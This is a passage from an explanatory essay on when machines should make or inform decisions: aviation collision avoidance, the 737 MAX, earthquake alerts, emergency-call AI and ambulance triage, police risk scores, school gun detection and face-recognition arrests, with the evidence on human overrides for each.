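According to the FAA, there would have been no collision if both crews had followed TCAS. There would very probably also have been none if both had ignored it. The planes collided at 34,890 feet, so if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The deadly combination was one crew treating TCAS as an order and the other treating it as advice, as each had been trained to do. The Boeing operator's manual told pilots to obey TCAS, while the Tupolev's manual made the controller's instructions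 the most important tool. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control, but also told pilots to follow TCAS against a controller's instructions.

There had been a warning 17 months earlier in Japan, when a controller mixed up two flight numbers and told the crew of a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. They did so although TCAS told them to climb, while the other plane's crew descended as TCAS instructed. The crews saw each other in time to avoid a collision, but the 747's last-second dive seriously injured nine people.

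The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) clarified which instruction takes priority in rules that applied from 27 November 2003. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the current British text, requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless this would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. The text also defines when the controller stops being responsible for keeping the affected aircraft apart and when that responsibility resumes.

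The machine's authority is brief, because resolution advisories usually come 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, according to ICAO guidance. *ACAS Bulletin 22* reminds pilots that they must obey the controller until a resolution advisory appears. It discusses crews who instead manoeuvred because of a traffic advisory or the TCAS display alone, giving advice more authority than it had been assigned.

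Pilots have also made the opposite mistake. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used European radar recordings and concluded that pilots often do not fly resolution advisories correctly. A shorter account by the same researchers, *What's Going On Up There?*, covers nine million flight hours and found that pilots followed only 38% of advisories. In 58% of cases, they did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. Compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after the advisory, but almost a third of responses were still incorrect. According to FlightGlobal, the researchers acknowledged that their data could not directly show whether safety had suffered. Still, two decades after Überlingen, pilots often did not follow TCAS advisories correctly, even though the system had formal authority. Airbus now offers an autopilot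 and flight-guidance function that helps crews follow the advisories.

### Earthquake warnings

Earthquake warning systems detect earthquakes that have already started rather than predicting them. Sensors near the source pick up the first waves, and a radio or telephone signal then travels ahead of the slower, more damaging ones. People farther away may get several seconds of warning or, occasionally, more than a minute.

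In Japan, seismometers can automatically cut power to high-speed trains and apply their brakes. They did this during the magnitude-9 earthquake of March 2011, before the strongest shaking reached the tracks, and no high-speed train carrying passengers derailed. The braking may not be the only reason, since the railway had also strengthened its viaducts after earlier earthquakes. But a train that is slowing down is safer than one at full speed, and a needless stop does little more than delay passengers.

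Google's earthquake warning system for Android phones, which detects shaking through the motion sensors of many phones, failed in Turkey in February 2023. Its higher alert sounds a loud alarm even on a silenced phone, while the lower one doesn't override "do not disturb". The first earthquake struck at 4:17 in the morning, so only the higher alert would have woken people. The BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that Google sent the higher alert to 469 phones, although ten million people could have received it with up to 35 seconds' notice. The software had estimated the magnitude at 4.5 to 4.9 when it was 7.8, so the earthquake released at least 20,000 times as much energy as the estimate implied.

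When Google's researchers changed the algorithm and reran it on the first earthquake, it generated ten million of the higher alerts. That is encouraging, but fitting an algorithm to a past earthquake is easier than handling the next one. Very large earthquakes are rare, so engineers have few chances to test a system on them.

The American system ShakeAlert made the opposite error on 4 December 2025, when it announced a magnitude-5.9 earthquake in Nevada that had not happened. Reuters reported that phones buzzed around San Francisco, about 180 miles away. In *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), the USGS, which runs the system, traces the alert to false readings from five stations. Three had the same communications fault, one had a broken seismometer, and one picked up local noise. The software's safeguards against false signals were insufficient. Agreement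 between several sensors is weaker evidence when one fault can affect them together.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had software, also with fixed rules, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. This software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was meant to act when the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, since a wing at too steep an angle loses lift. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how false readings led to two crashes that killed 346 people.

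On 28 October 2018, the crew of a Lion Air flight to Jakarta struggled with MCAS because a newly fitted sensor was faulty. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told them to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser, the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. They landed safely, but the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log. The next day, a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times amid confusing warnings, and the pilots eventually could not recover.

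A working override therefore existed, and one crew had used it the day before, but the second crew lacked the knowledge to use it in time. The National's *US politicians blame Boeing and regulators for 737 Max flaws* notes that Boeing did not disclose MCAS in the crew manuals. According to CBS News, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds, according to the House report quoted by Courthouse News.

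The Federal Aviation Administration issued an emergency directive for pilots after the first crash, but it did not prevent the second. In March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX began giving false readings soon after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight. Better information for crews might have helped, but it could not make a single sensor reliable. Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) reports that the FAA required MCAS to use data from both sensors before the 737 MAX returned to service.

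### What the successes have in common

The successful devices share five conditions, and MCAS met only some of them.

| Condition | Defibrillator | TCAS | Automatic train brakes | MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only seconds to act | Each minute's delay costs lives | 15 to 35 seconds | Seconds to about a minute | Yes, if the nose really was too high |
| A narrow, measurable question | Is this rhythm shockable? | Are these aircraft about to collide? | Is strong shaking on its way? | Is the nose too high? |
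| Tested accuracy | Published goals and checked recordings | Trials and years of flights | Tests on past earthquakes | Inadequate for a failed sensor |
| Quick feedback | A new check within minutes | Constant recalculation | Shaking arrives or doesn't | Crews felt the dive but could not tell why |
| A bounded action | One shock, then a new check | A short climb or descent | The train stops | Repeated dives |

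A machine is not necessarily good at a decision just because a person has too little time to make it. MCAS made a narrow decision with little time available, and people still died because its measurement was wrong and it could repeat the same action until the crew lost control. The other conditions limit how often a machine is wrong and how much damage each error does.

Someone must also decide in advance which instructions each person will follow. At Überlingen, TCAS met all five conditions and issued the right instructions, but one of the two flight crews had learned a different rule about whether to follow them.

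### Predicting what people will do

These machines depended on predictions about how people would behave, and those predictions were among the things that failed. TCAS worked only if both crews obeyed it, and Boeing's safety case for MCAS relied on pilots to respond within seconds. Both predictions were about trained professionals doing a familiar job. A police force trying to predict whether a man will attack his former partner again has a much harder task.

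Spanish officers have up to 72 hours to revise a VioGén assessment, so lack of time, the main reason for letting a defibrillator act without human approval, does not apply. When police have only seconds, for instance because a man is breaking down a door, a forecast of his conduct over the next three months is of little help because they need to know what he is doing now.

The answer also can't be measured in the same way. A physician can examine an ECG and say whether the heart was fibrillating, and a cardiac arrest during an emergency call is already happening. No examination of a man today can establish what he will do months from now, since he may not have decided yet. TCAS also predicts the future, but over 35 seconds an aircraft's speed and weight rule out most alternatives. Over several months, a man might find a new partner, lose his job or change his mind because an officer visited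 him.

Accuracy is harder to test because protection changes the outcome. If police guard a woman and her former partner stays away, the prediction may have been wrong or the protection may have worked. Domestic homicide is also so rare that even very accurate software would give mostly false warnings. No existing risk score comes close to the accuracy of the Paris AED, which caught 94.9% of fibrillation cases with a false-alarm rate of 0.6%. If software predicted domestic homicide that accurately, fewer than 5% of its warnings would be correct at the rate of killings among the women in VioGén (about 0.03%).

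A defender of prediction could reply that algorithms should be compared with human judgement, which may be worse. Raz's condition for justified authority depends on the same kind of comparison, and most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did worse than an algorithm. This is a good reason to take scores seriously, but an average advantage does not show that people should lose the power to correct a particular error, such as a form that omits what the neighbours heard. Police officers often have extra evidence of this kind, which an AED's user lacks.

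Feedback is also slow and lopsided. A paramedic learns within minutes whether a shock restored a heartbeat, but an officer may wait months to learn that a low score was wrong. The officer may never learn that a high score was wrong, because when someone does no harm, there is no visible event to reveal the error.

The condition about bounded action is the easiest to meet, because the police can choose a smaller action. Detention or an electronic tag can make a man lose his job and can last for weeks after the prediction has gone out of date. Automatically reminding an officer to ring a woman within a day does much less harm if the score is wrong. The call still takes time from other cases and can endanger the woman if her violent partner answers, so the officer should be free to choose when and how to contact her.

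## Emergency calls: alerts, priorities and automated call-takers

Software that analyses emergency calls has much weaker evidence than a defibrillator, which measures the heart's electrical signal, because it has only what a frightened caller says about the patient. Emergency services use such software to alert call-takers to danger, to recommend which patient gets the next ambulance, and to answer the phone. A trained person is still on the line after an alert, but when software answers the phone, some callers may never reach a person.

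### Detecting a cardiac arrest by phone

A call-taker can talk a caller through chest compressions, but only after recognising that the patient's heart has stopped. Callers often describe a cardiac arrest as something else, such as a faint or a fit. According to *Outline and validation of a new dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation educational bundle*, studies have found that dispatchers recognise between 46% and 98% of cardiac arrests during the call.

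The best-studied detection software runs at the emergency medical centre in Copenhagen, where nurses and paramedics answer about 130,000 emergency calls a year. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* explains that one neural network turns the call's audio into text, and a second program, a classifier, estimates from the text whether the patient is in cardiac arrest. The classifier updates its estimate every second, using everything said so far. If the estimate passes a set threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen. The alert gives no reasons, and *Building a Machine Learning-based Ambulance Dispatch Triage Model for Emergency Medical Services* notes that the software's details are proprietary.

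In 2019 the Copenhagen researchers compared the software with dispatchers on recordings of past calls, 108,607 of them according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*. The software had a sensitivity of 84.1%, about 10 percentage points higher than the dispatchers', and a specificity of 97.3%, slightly lower than theirs. This suggested that dispatchers would recognise more arrests with the software than without it.

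*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of this. From September 2018 to December 2019, the software analysed 169,049 live calls. When it detected a possible cardiac arrest, the trial randomly showed the dispatcher an alert or withheld it. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they had to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately. The trial randomised 5,242 calls. After excluding false alerts and some other calls, such as those in which someone had already started compressions, the researchers compared 654 confirmed arrests.

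| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher gave instructions for compressions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Yet the software had performed as well as in 2019, with a sensitivity of 85.0% across all the calls it analysed, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. If dispatchers in the group that saw the alerts had accepted every alert, they would have recognised 22 more arrests, and the others about 20 seconds sooner on average.

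### Why the alerts made so little difference

Blomberg and colleagues suggest that dispatchers did not follow the alerts mainly because they did not trust them enough. They regret not training the dispatchers more and want the software to raise fewer false alarms. Only 17.8% of its alerts were correct, because cardiac arrests made up just 0.7% of calls. When dispatchers suspected an arrest themselves, they were right 55.8% of the time. Dispatchers who had sent a doctor to several false alarms had some reason to hesitate before acting on another alert.

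Dispatchers may also have learned from the alerts they saw and become better at recognising arrests when the alert was hidden, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

The trial was also ill-suited to detecting a benefit. Blomberg and colleagues had planned it around an improvement of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers who saw no alert already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so alerts could have added at most 9.5 points. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 7. Even a 3-point gain could save lives in a large city, so alerts may still be useful. The trial does show that comparing software with people in a laboratory is a poor way to predict what people will do with the software.

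If dispatchers in both groups had accepted every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra urgent journeys for each extra arrest recognised, and not all of the patients whose arrests were recognised would have survived. Dispatchers could instead respond to an alert by asking again whether the patient is breathing normally. This would take little time, because the software flagged only about 12 calls a day across the whole centre. The trial did not test this as a separate rule.

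The trial randomised only calls that the software had flagged, so it also could not show whether the software made dispatchers less careful when no alert appeared. Any such effect would matter because the software missed 15% of arrests. The software also could not analyse a quarter of the centre's calls during the trial because its servers were overloaded.

There seems to have been no second randomised trial of cardiac-arrest alerts. *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings*, a review, found that studies testing such tools on live calls are uncommon and mentions one randomised trial of cardiac-arrest recognition. Call centres have meanwhile adopted other kinds of live assistance. In Snohomish County, Washington, a program called Cora follows emergency calls and ticks off the information the dispatcher has collected. KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers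 with 911 calls* reports that it suggests questions but does not tell dispatchers what to say.

### Seattle's prompts to send callers elsewhere

Seattle's fire department, by contrast, uses live prompts to divert minor medical calls to a nurse line in Texas. Software from the Danish company Corti analyses all the city's medical 911 calls, and when it classifies a caller's problem as minor, a message on the dispatcher's screen suggests the transfer. Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, revealed that the prompts had been running since December 2023 without any notice to callers or public review. One of the department's assistant chiefs said it had earlier used Corti's software only to check completed calls.

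The nurses can give advice, arrange a video appointment, send the caller to a clinic by Uber or order an ambulance. Seattle has a limited number of ambulances, and someone with a mild rash does not need one. But an ambulance that a nurse orders is exempt from the city's normal time limits, and the city does not track how long it takes to arrive.

This reverses the consequences of an error. A false alert in Copenhagen sends an ambulance to someone who may not need it, whereas a wrong prompt in Seattle can send a seriously ill person to a nurse line, where an ambulance may take hours. Pamela Hogan, aged 71, waited more than ten hours after a dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line in 2022, and was later found dead in her apartment. The ambulance contractor, American Medical Response, has since settled a lawsuit by her estate. The live prompts did not exist in 2022 and played no part in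 her death, but her case shows the harm a wrong transfer could do.

The prompts are formally advisory. The assistant chief told Beekman that the dispatcher has "the ultimate authority" and that nobody penalises dispatchers for ignoring a prompt. There is also some evidence that dispatchers do not always follow the prompts. Michael Sayre, the department's medical director and a co-author of the Copenhagen trial, had hoped that the prompts would make dispatchers use the nurse line at similar rates, but this did not happen. If every dispatcher had followed every prompt, their rates should have moved closer together.

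The prompts may still have changed what happened to many callers. In its publicity, Corti credited them with a 50% increase in transfers to the nurse line, which the department later corrected to 32%. Without a comparison group, it is unclear how much of the increase the prompts caused, and even less clear whether the extra transfers were right. Checking that would require knowing how many of those callers got worse, rang back or needed an ambulance after all, but the department told Beekman that it had no outcome figures to share. Sayre nevertheless said in 2025 that the system had been validated and that the next step was to use it for more serious calls.

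Beekman's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* reports on a later council hearing, where officials said the University of Washington was evaluating the program. The fire chief again stressed that dispatchers decide, but said the contractor was responsible for tracking nurse-line ambulances because those calls were "now out of our system". Dispatchers cannot learn which prompts to distrust if they never find out what happened to the people they transferred.

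Some of these problems were foreseeable. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) reports that a city technology officer warned the department in 2019 about bias in life-or-death decisions and recommended a plan to share details with the public. Her memo mentioned accents, disabilities and race, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026), and experts now want the department to suspend the prompts until it completes a public evaluation. Software that analyses speech may mishear a caller because of their accent and mistake a serious complaint for a minor one. A dispatcher who also struggles to understand the caller may be more inclined to accept the prompt.

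The city has handled a newer Corti product more openly. The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) covers an app that transcribes paramedics' conversations with patients. Paramedics must tell patients about the app, and patients can refuse it. The assessment does not cover the 911 prompts, which affect whether a paramedic comes.

### Choosing who gets the next ambulance

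When two patients need an ambulance and only one ambulance is free, one patient has to wait. Software that ranks the patients therefore has more direct influence than software that issues alerts, because a dispatcher can often act on an alert without taking resources from anyone else.

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of such a ranking in two Swedish regions, Uppsala and Västmanland. The regions have 32 ambulances between them at peak hours. Nurses there answer the calls and assign priorities, and a separate dispatcher sends the ambulances. The trial covered adults whom a nurse had judged to need an ambulance but not an urgent one. It excluded more urgent patients, partly for safety and partly because the regions usually keep an ambulance in reserve for them.

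Whenever an ambulance became free and at least two eligible patients were waiting, the dispatcher selected those patients on the screen and pressed a button. In half of these situations, chosen at random, the software marked the patient with the highest risk score. In the rest, it calculated the scores but hid them. The dispatcher then discussed the patients with the nurses and sent the ambulance to whichever one they thought needed it most. Dispatchers left out cases where something other than medical need would determine the choice, such as distance or a patient lying outdoors in the cold.

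The crew later measured each patient's vital signs, such as pulse, breathing and temperature. The researchers used these to calculate the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a standard measure of how ill someone is. They counted a decision as correct if the first ambulance had gone to the patient with the highest NEWS, or if the patients tied.

| How the ambulance was assigned | Correct decisions |
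|---|---|
| At random (simulated) | 55.7% |
| By staff without the score (585 situations) | 62.5% |
| By staff with the score (660 situations) | 68.3% |
| By the score alone (estimated afterwards) | 72.2% |

The score helped, but the evidence is fragile. The difference between staff with and without it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047), and Spangler and colleagues warn that using a different random seed to fill in missing vital signs could change whether the result was significant. They stopped at 1,245 situations instead of the planned 1,500 because one of them needed the results for a doctoral thesis. Some dispatchers also appear to have repeated the comparison when the score was hidden, hoping to see it. The trial did not measure whether the score saved lives.

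### How a recommended order settles who waits

Staff sent the ambulance to the highest-scoring patient in 80.9% of cases when they could see the score and in 54.0% when they could not, a difference of about 27 percentage points. In Copenhagen, showing a correct alert changed the chance of recognition by less than 3 points. The tasks differ, but one likely reason for the larger effect in Sweden is that staff there had to choose somebody, and with patients who all seemed moderately ill, they often had no strong reason to prefer someone other than the highest-scoring patient.

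Over nearly four years, the share of cases in which staff followed the score showed no significant trend and, if anything, fell slightly. However, staff in a trial know that researchers are watching, and these staff also had to talk to the nurses before each decision, which gave them a regular source of other evidence.

Their overrides, however, seem to have made decisions worse on average, since the score alone would have been right about 4 percentage points more often. The screen showed whether the software had high or low confidence in its ranking. This was useful because the score alone would have been right in 78.5% of high-confidence cases and 67.4% of low-confidence ones. Yet staff followed the ranking almost equally often in both, 81.7% and 80.3% of the time. They might have done better by overriding it only in low-confidence cases.

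The case for always following the score depends on whether NEWS is the right measure of need. Someone with a stroke or a badly broken hip can have fairly normal vital signs, so a nurse who puts that patient first may be making a sensible decision that the trial counts as an error. The software tended to prioritise patients with breathing difficulty or fever more than the staff did, and those problems directly affect the vital signs in NEWS.

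The score also depends on a judgement about what counts as need. It combines the estimated chances of four outcomes, which Spangler and colleagues weighted 4, 2, 1 and 1 so that the score would behave like NEWS. In the invented example below, those weights put patient A first, but equal weights would put patient B first.

| Estimated chance of each outcome | Weight | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|---|
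| Abnormal findings when the crew arrives | 4 | 40% | 20% |
| Journey to hospital with lights and sirens | 2 | 10% | 10% |
| Treatment by the crew | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Hospital admission or death | 1 | 40% | 80% |
| Total with these weights | | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Total with equal weights | | 1.4 | 1.9 |

A dispatcher who sees only a mark beside patient A's name cannot tell that the order would change if the service gave more weight to hospital admission. However careful she is, the service still has to decide which kinds of harm matter most.

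Patient B may then be passed over again for a new caller, like the elderly woman in the earlier queue example. The score uses what staff recorded during the call, so if B gets worse while waiting, the ranking will not reflect this unless someone rings back and updates the record. A service can limit the danger by calling waiting patients regularly and setting a maximum wait, after which a person must review the case whatever its score.

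With the score, the median time from the start of a comparison to sending an ambulance fell from 202 seconds to 96. Staff may have agreed sooner because the score settled easy cases, which would be a clear benefit. Or they may have discussed the patients less, which would weaken the human check that makes the score advisory. The trial data cannot show which explanation is correct.

### Voice agents on non-emergency lines

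An automated call-taker can resolve a call without any human check. In March 2026 the San Diego County Sheriff's Office launched a voice agent called Hyper on its non-emergency line, which receives 1,200 to 1,800 calls a day. Hyper does not answer 911 calls. According to Police1, it offers callers a choice of English or Spanish, then asks why they are calling and any follow-up questions. It can then answer a question, text a link or connect the caller to the right agency, for instance when someone calls the sheriff about a city of San Diego service. It handles up to 20% of the line's calls.

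The agent transfers a caller to the 911 operator queue if it detects an emergency, such as a crime in progress, if the caller asks for an operator, or if it is unsure how to help. The last two conditions are useful safeguards because they do not require the software to recognise danger. However, neither helps if the software confidently misunderstands a caller who assumes they have been understood.

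The office tested the agent for six months before launch. Staff gave it tens of thousands of recorded calls, tried to confuse it and reported errors to the supplier. They then let it answer live calls for five minutes at a time, later ten and eventually a few hours, while they watched and could step in. They left it on around the clock only after it had performed well during the 12 busiest hours of the day.

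The office introduced the agent carefully and says it continues to monitor and adjust the system. But Police1's account does not identify anyone who now reviews the calls that the agent completes without a transfer.

In Snohomish County, dispatchers seem to review calls after the county's AI agent, Ava, takes them. Ava has handled more than 220,000 non-emergency calls since 2024 and ranks them by urgency. When a reporter for FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI* made a test call about a car parked in a fire lane, Ava took the details and said that a dispatcher would review them. A review can catch a missed emergency only if it happens soon enough, and a call that Ava ranks low may wait longest for one.

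The San Diego office explained its AI agent to the public better than to its own staff. Some dispatchers worried that they needed the agent's permission to send a deputy. They were wrong, but a dispatcher who believes this may treat the software as being in charge. An hour of training would presumably have prevented this confusion.

### The operators' case

The practical argument for voice agents is strong. In both counties, as in most American centres, the same staff answer emergency and non-emergency calls. Max Keenan, who runs Aurelian, the company behind Ava, told FOX 13 Seattle that centres train staff "as Navy SEALs and use them as mall cops". Before San Diego introduced its agent, callers might wait 20 minutes before learning that they had rung the wrong agency. In Snohomish County, callers could wait 10 to 15 minutes, and non-emergency calls had risen by 90% in five years.

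Captain Nathan Rowley, who commands the San Diego centre, says waits on the non-emergency line have halved and operators now answer 911 calls faster. These are early figures from the office itself, which was also setting up a ten-person team to take non-emergency calls from home. Still, removing up to a fifth of the calls very likely made some difference.

Aurelian claims much more automation than San Diego reports. The company says its agent handles about three-quarters of non-emergency calls, according to TechRadar's *AI is coming to 911 dispatch centers*. That figure measures how much work the agent saves, not how often it is right, and it would rise if the agent wrongly closed an emergency call.

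### Deciding that a call is not an emergency

Supporters of call automation often propose that AI handle routine calls and people handle dangerous ones. Police1's *How AI call automation can ease the strain on 911 centers* assigns noise and parking complaints to the software and reserves domestic violence, medical emergencies and suicidal callers for humans. But someone or something first has to work out which kind of call it is. If the man in the earlier example, who heard shouting and a heavy fall in the flat next door, rings the non-emergency line and begins by complaining about the noise, the AI agent has to discover that a woman may be injured. It also has to recognise a possible emergency when a caller plays down chest pain because he does not want to make a fuss.

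Classifying most calls, such as questions about court opening hours, has no bearing on anyone's life, but the agent has to classify every call before anyone knows which ones are dangerous. If it closes a dangerous one, the caller may stop seeking help. Deciding that a call is not an emergency is therefore a life-or-death decision whenever an emergency is possible and no person will check in time. EU law similarly classes software that evaluates emergency calls as high-risk.

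This doesn't mean that a person must answer every call. People miss emergencies too, and a caller on hold for 15 minutes has nobody to recognise one. Suppose 1,000 people with hidden emergencies ring a non-emergency line, and an agent recognises 950 of them at once. Those 950 may be better off than if they had waited for a human. The other 50 may be worse off, if a human would have understood them. If the old wait would have seriously harmed 40 of the 950, and the agent's mistakes seriously harm 25 of the 50, the agent does more good than harm. If the wait would have harmed only 10, it does more harm than good. (All these numbers are invented.)

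Miss rates would settle much of this argument, but neither Aurelian nor the two counties seem to have published any for the counties' agents. The reports give waiting times, call volumes and hours saved, which are easier to count. A missed emergency may appear in the agent's own records only as a successfully completed call.

Reviewing a small sample would not be enough. If staff listened to 300 completed calls and found no missed emergencies, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. San Diego's agent may complete around 300 calls a day, so it could still be missing three emergencies daily. If staff checked 3,000 calls and found none, the rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, or roughly 110 missed emergencies a year. A centre could search more efficiently by matching completed calls with later 911 calls, ambulance journeys and police reports from the same number or address,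 and listening to the matches. It would also need to do this for calls that humans answered before the agent was introduced, to tell whether the agent misses more emergencies than they did.

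## Police alerts and identifications

Police alert software can lead to too weak a response, as medical software does when it wrongly diverts a sick caller from an ambulance, but a false alert can also bring armed officers to an innocent person. A common safeguard is the rule that software output is only a lead to investigate, never the sole ground for force or arrest. Schools that buy weapon detectors make similar promises. The Banner's *AI-powered weapons detection system coming to county schools* quotes a Maryland safety official who told families in 2026 that a new product "does not make decisions or take action on its own".

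The rule has some support in court. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud in 2024 after a face-recognition match. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Prosecutors had dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he was not at the bank. The ruling is preliminary, and the detective may still show that he had other evidence. But Osorio went to jail even though, according to his complaint, the police department's policy already treated matches as leads only.

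### The snack bag at Kenwood High School

In Baltimore County, Maryland, people reviewed an alert, correctly rejected it, and armed police came anyway. The county's schools use Omnilert, software that searches camera images for guns. Under the procedure described in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff in the district's safety department review each alert. If they validate it, they notify the police, and if they cancel it, nobody takes further action. Principals and other staff receive the same alerts, but only for awareness.

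On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with three friends outside Kenwood High School for a ride home from football practice. He had a bag of Doritos. The timeline below draws on the district's account, the students' later lawsuit as reported in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*, and a state investigation covered by The Banner.

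| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Just before 7:04 pm | The software flags Allen, and Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the image and forward it |
| 7:04 | The alert reaches 15 people, five from the school system and ten from the police |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police sergeant review the alert and cancel it, and the system notifies everyone who received it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
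| 7:21 | The police send officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

At least six police cars came. Officers, many with guns drawn, ordered the four teenagers to their knees and handcuffed them. The lawsuit says officers searched all four, while CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* mentions a search of only one. The officers found no gun. According to WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*, they then gathered around the alert picture, and several concluded that the object looked more like a bag than a weapon.

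The reviewers had reached the same conclusion within two minutes, 15 minutes before the police set out. But their decision closed only the safety department's route to the police. The principal still had the original alert on her phone and could contact the school's officer directly. The cancellation was therefore a second message rather than a true veto, and each of the 15 recipients had to notice it.

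The principal apparently did not notice the cancellation. She told the state's inspector general for education that she opened the alert from a text message, watched the video, enlarged the image and tried to contact safety staff. She saw the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the grounds. The investigators found that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation text. However, a lawyer for the students says in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips* that the principal overrode the cancellation. Which account is right matters a good deal for blame but less for the system's design, because the principal could bring in armed police in either case.

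The officers were the last people who could have checked the alert before acting on it. They were responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", which did not mention that software had raised the alert or that three people had rejected it. The students' lawyers say the officers had the picture but did not study it before drawing their guns. The police maintain that the response was appropriate given the information they had at the time. These accounts could both be true, in which case the fault lies partly in what the precinct passed on.

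Omnilert told CBS News that the system had "operated as designed" (*A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*), and the school superintendent said much the same. This was true in the narrow sense that the software raised an alert and people reviewed it, but the design also sent the alert to people who could act on it before, or without, that review. Omnilert came closer to the problem in its later statement on the lawsuit, where it insisted that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled.

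### What "90%" meant

*Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2026) says the alert gave a 90% probability of a gun. The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* takes this to mean that 99% were false. That may slightly overstate the error rate, because the software could correctly detect a security officer's gun without anyone needing to call the police. Even so, a principal who saw "90%" would have greatly overestimated the danger.

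Most alerts are false because the danger is so rare, as with the illustrative call detector. One of the students' lawyers says the county gets 12 false alerts a day. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras, so each camera would produce a false alert about once every two years on average.

Omnilert has reason to tolerate false alerts because it considers a missed gun the worst possible outcome. Its product failed to detect a hidden gun before a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in January 2025. A low alert threshold is defensible as long as reviewers stop the false alerts.

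The district responded mainly with retraining and reminders. Training may help, but the inspector general could not confirm that the earlier sessions took place, because the district supplied no attendance records. The inspector general also recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, which seems more promising. If principals received only validated alerts, this principal would have had nothing to report. The district would then need a fallback for alerts that no reviewer answers, such as forwarding them automatically after a minute. The students similarly want a court to bar the system until the county has adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law.

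The inspector general found no racial bias in the software, which does not take race into account. This finding does not prove that the software is equally accurate for everyone, or that the people involved acted without bias. Allen's grandfather asked whether the principal would have contacted the police about white students, which cannot be determined by analyzing the software.

### From a photograph to a list of candidates

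Face recognition points police to a particular person, rather than to an object as a gun detector does. Police start with a "probe" image, such as a still from a shop camera. A neural network converts the face into a long list of numbers, and two photographs of the same person usually produce similar lists. The software compares the probe's list with that of every photograph in a database and displays the most similar photographs in ranked order.

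The detective sees a list of the people in the database who look most like the person in the image. If the culprit is not in the database, the top candidate is only the closest lookalike. Larger databases contain more lookalikes. If the software wrongly matched two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons (an invented rate), a search of 250,000 photographs would produce 2.5 false candidates on average, even if the culprit's photograph was not among them. Blurred images make errors more likely.

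Even a high similarity score measures only resemblance, not the chance of guilt. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports a score of 93% for Robert Dillon. Police arrested him in August 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home.

### Why a witness may add very little

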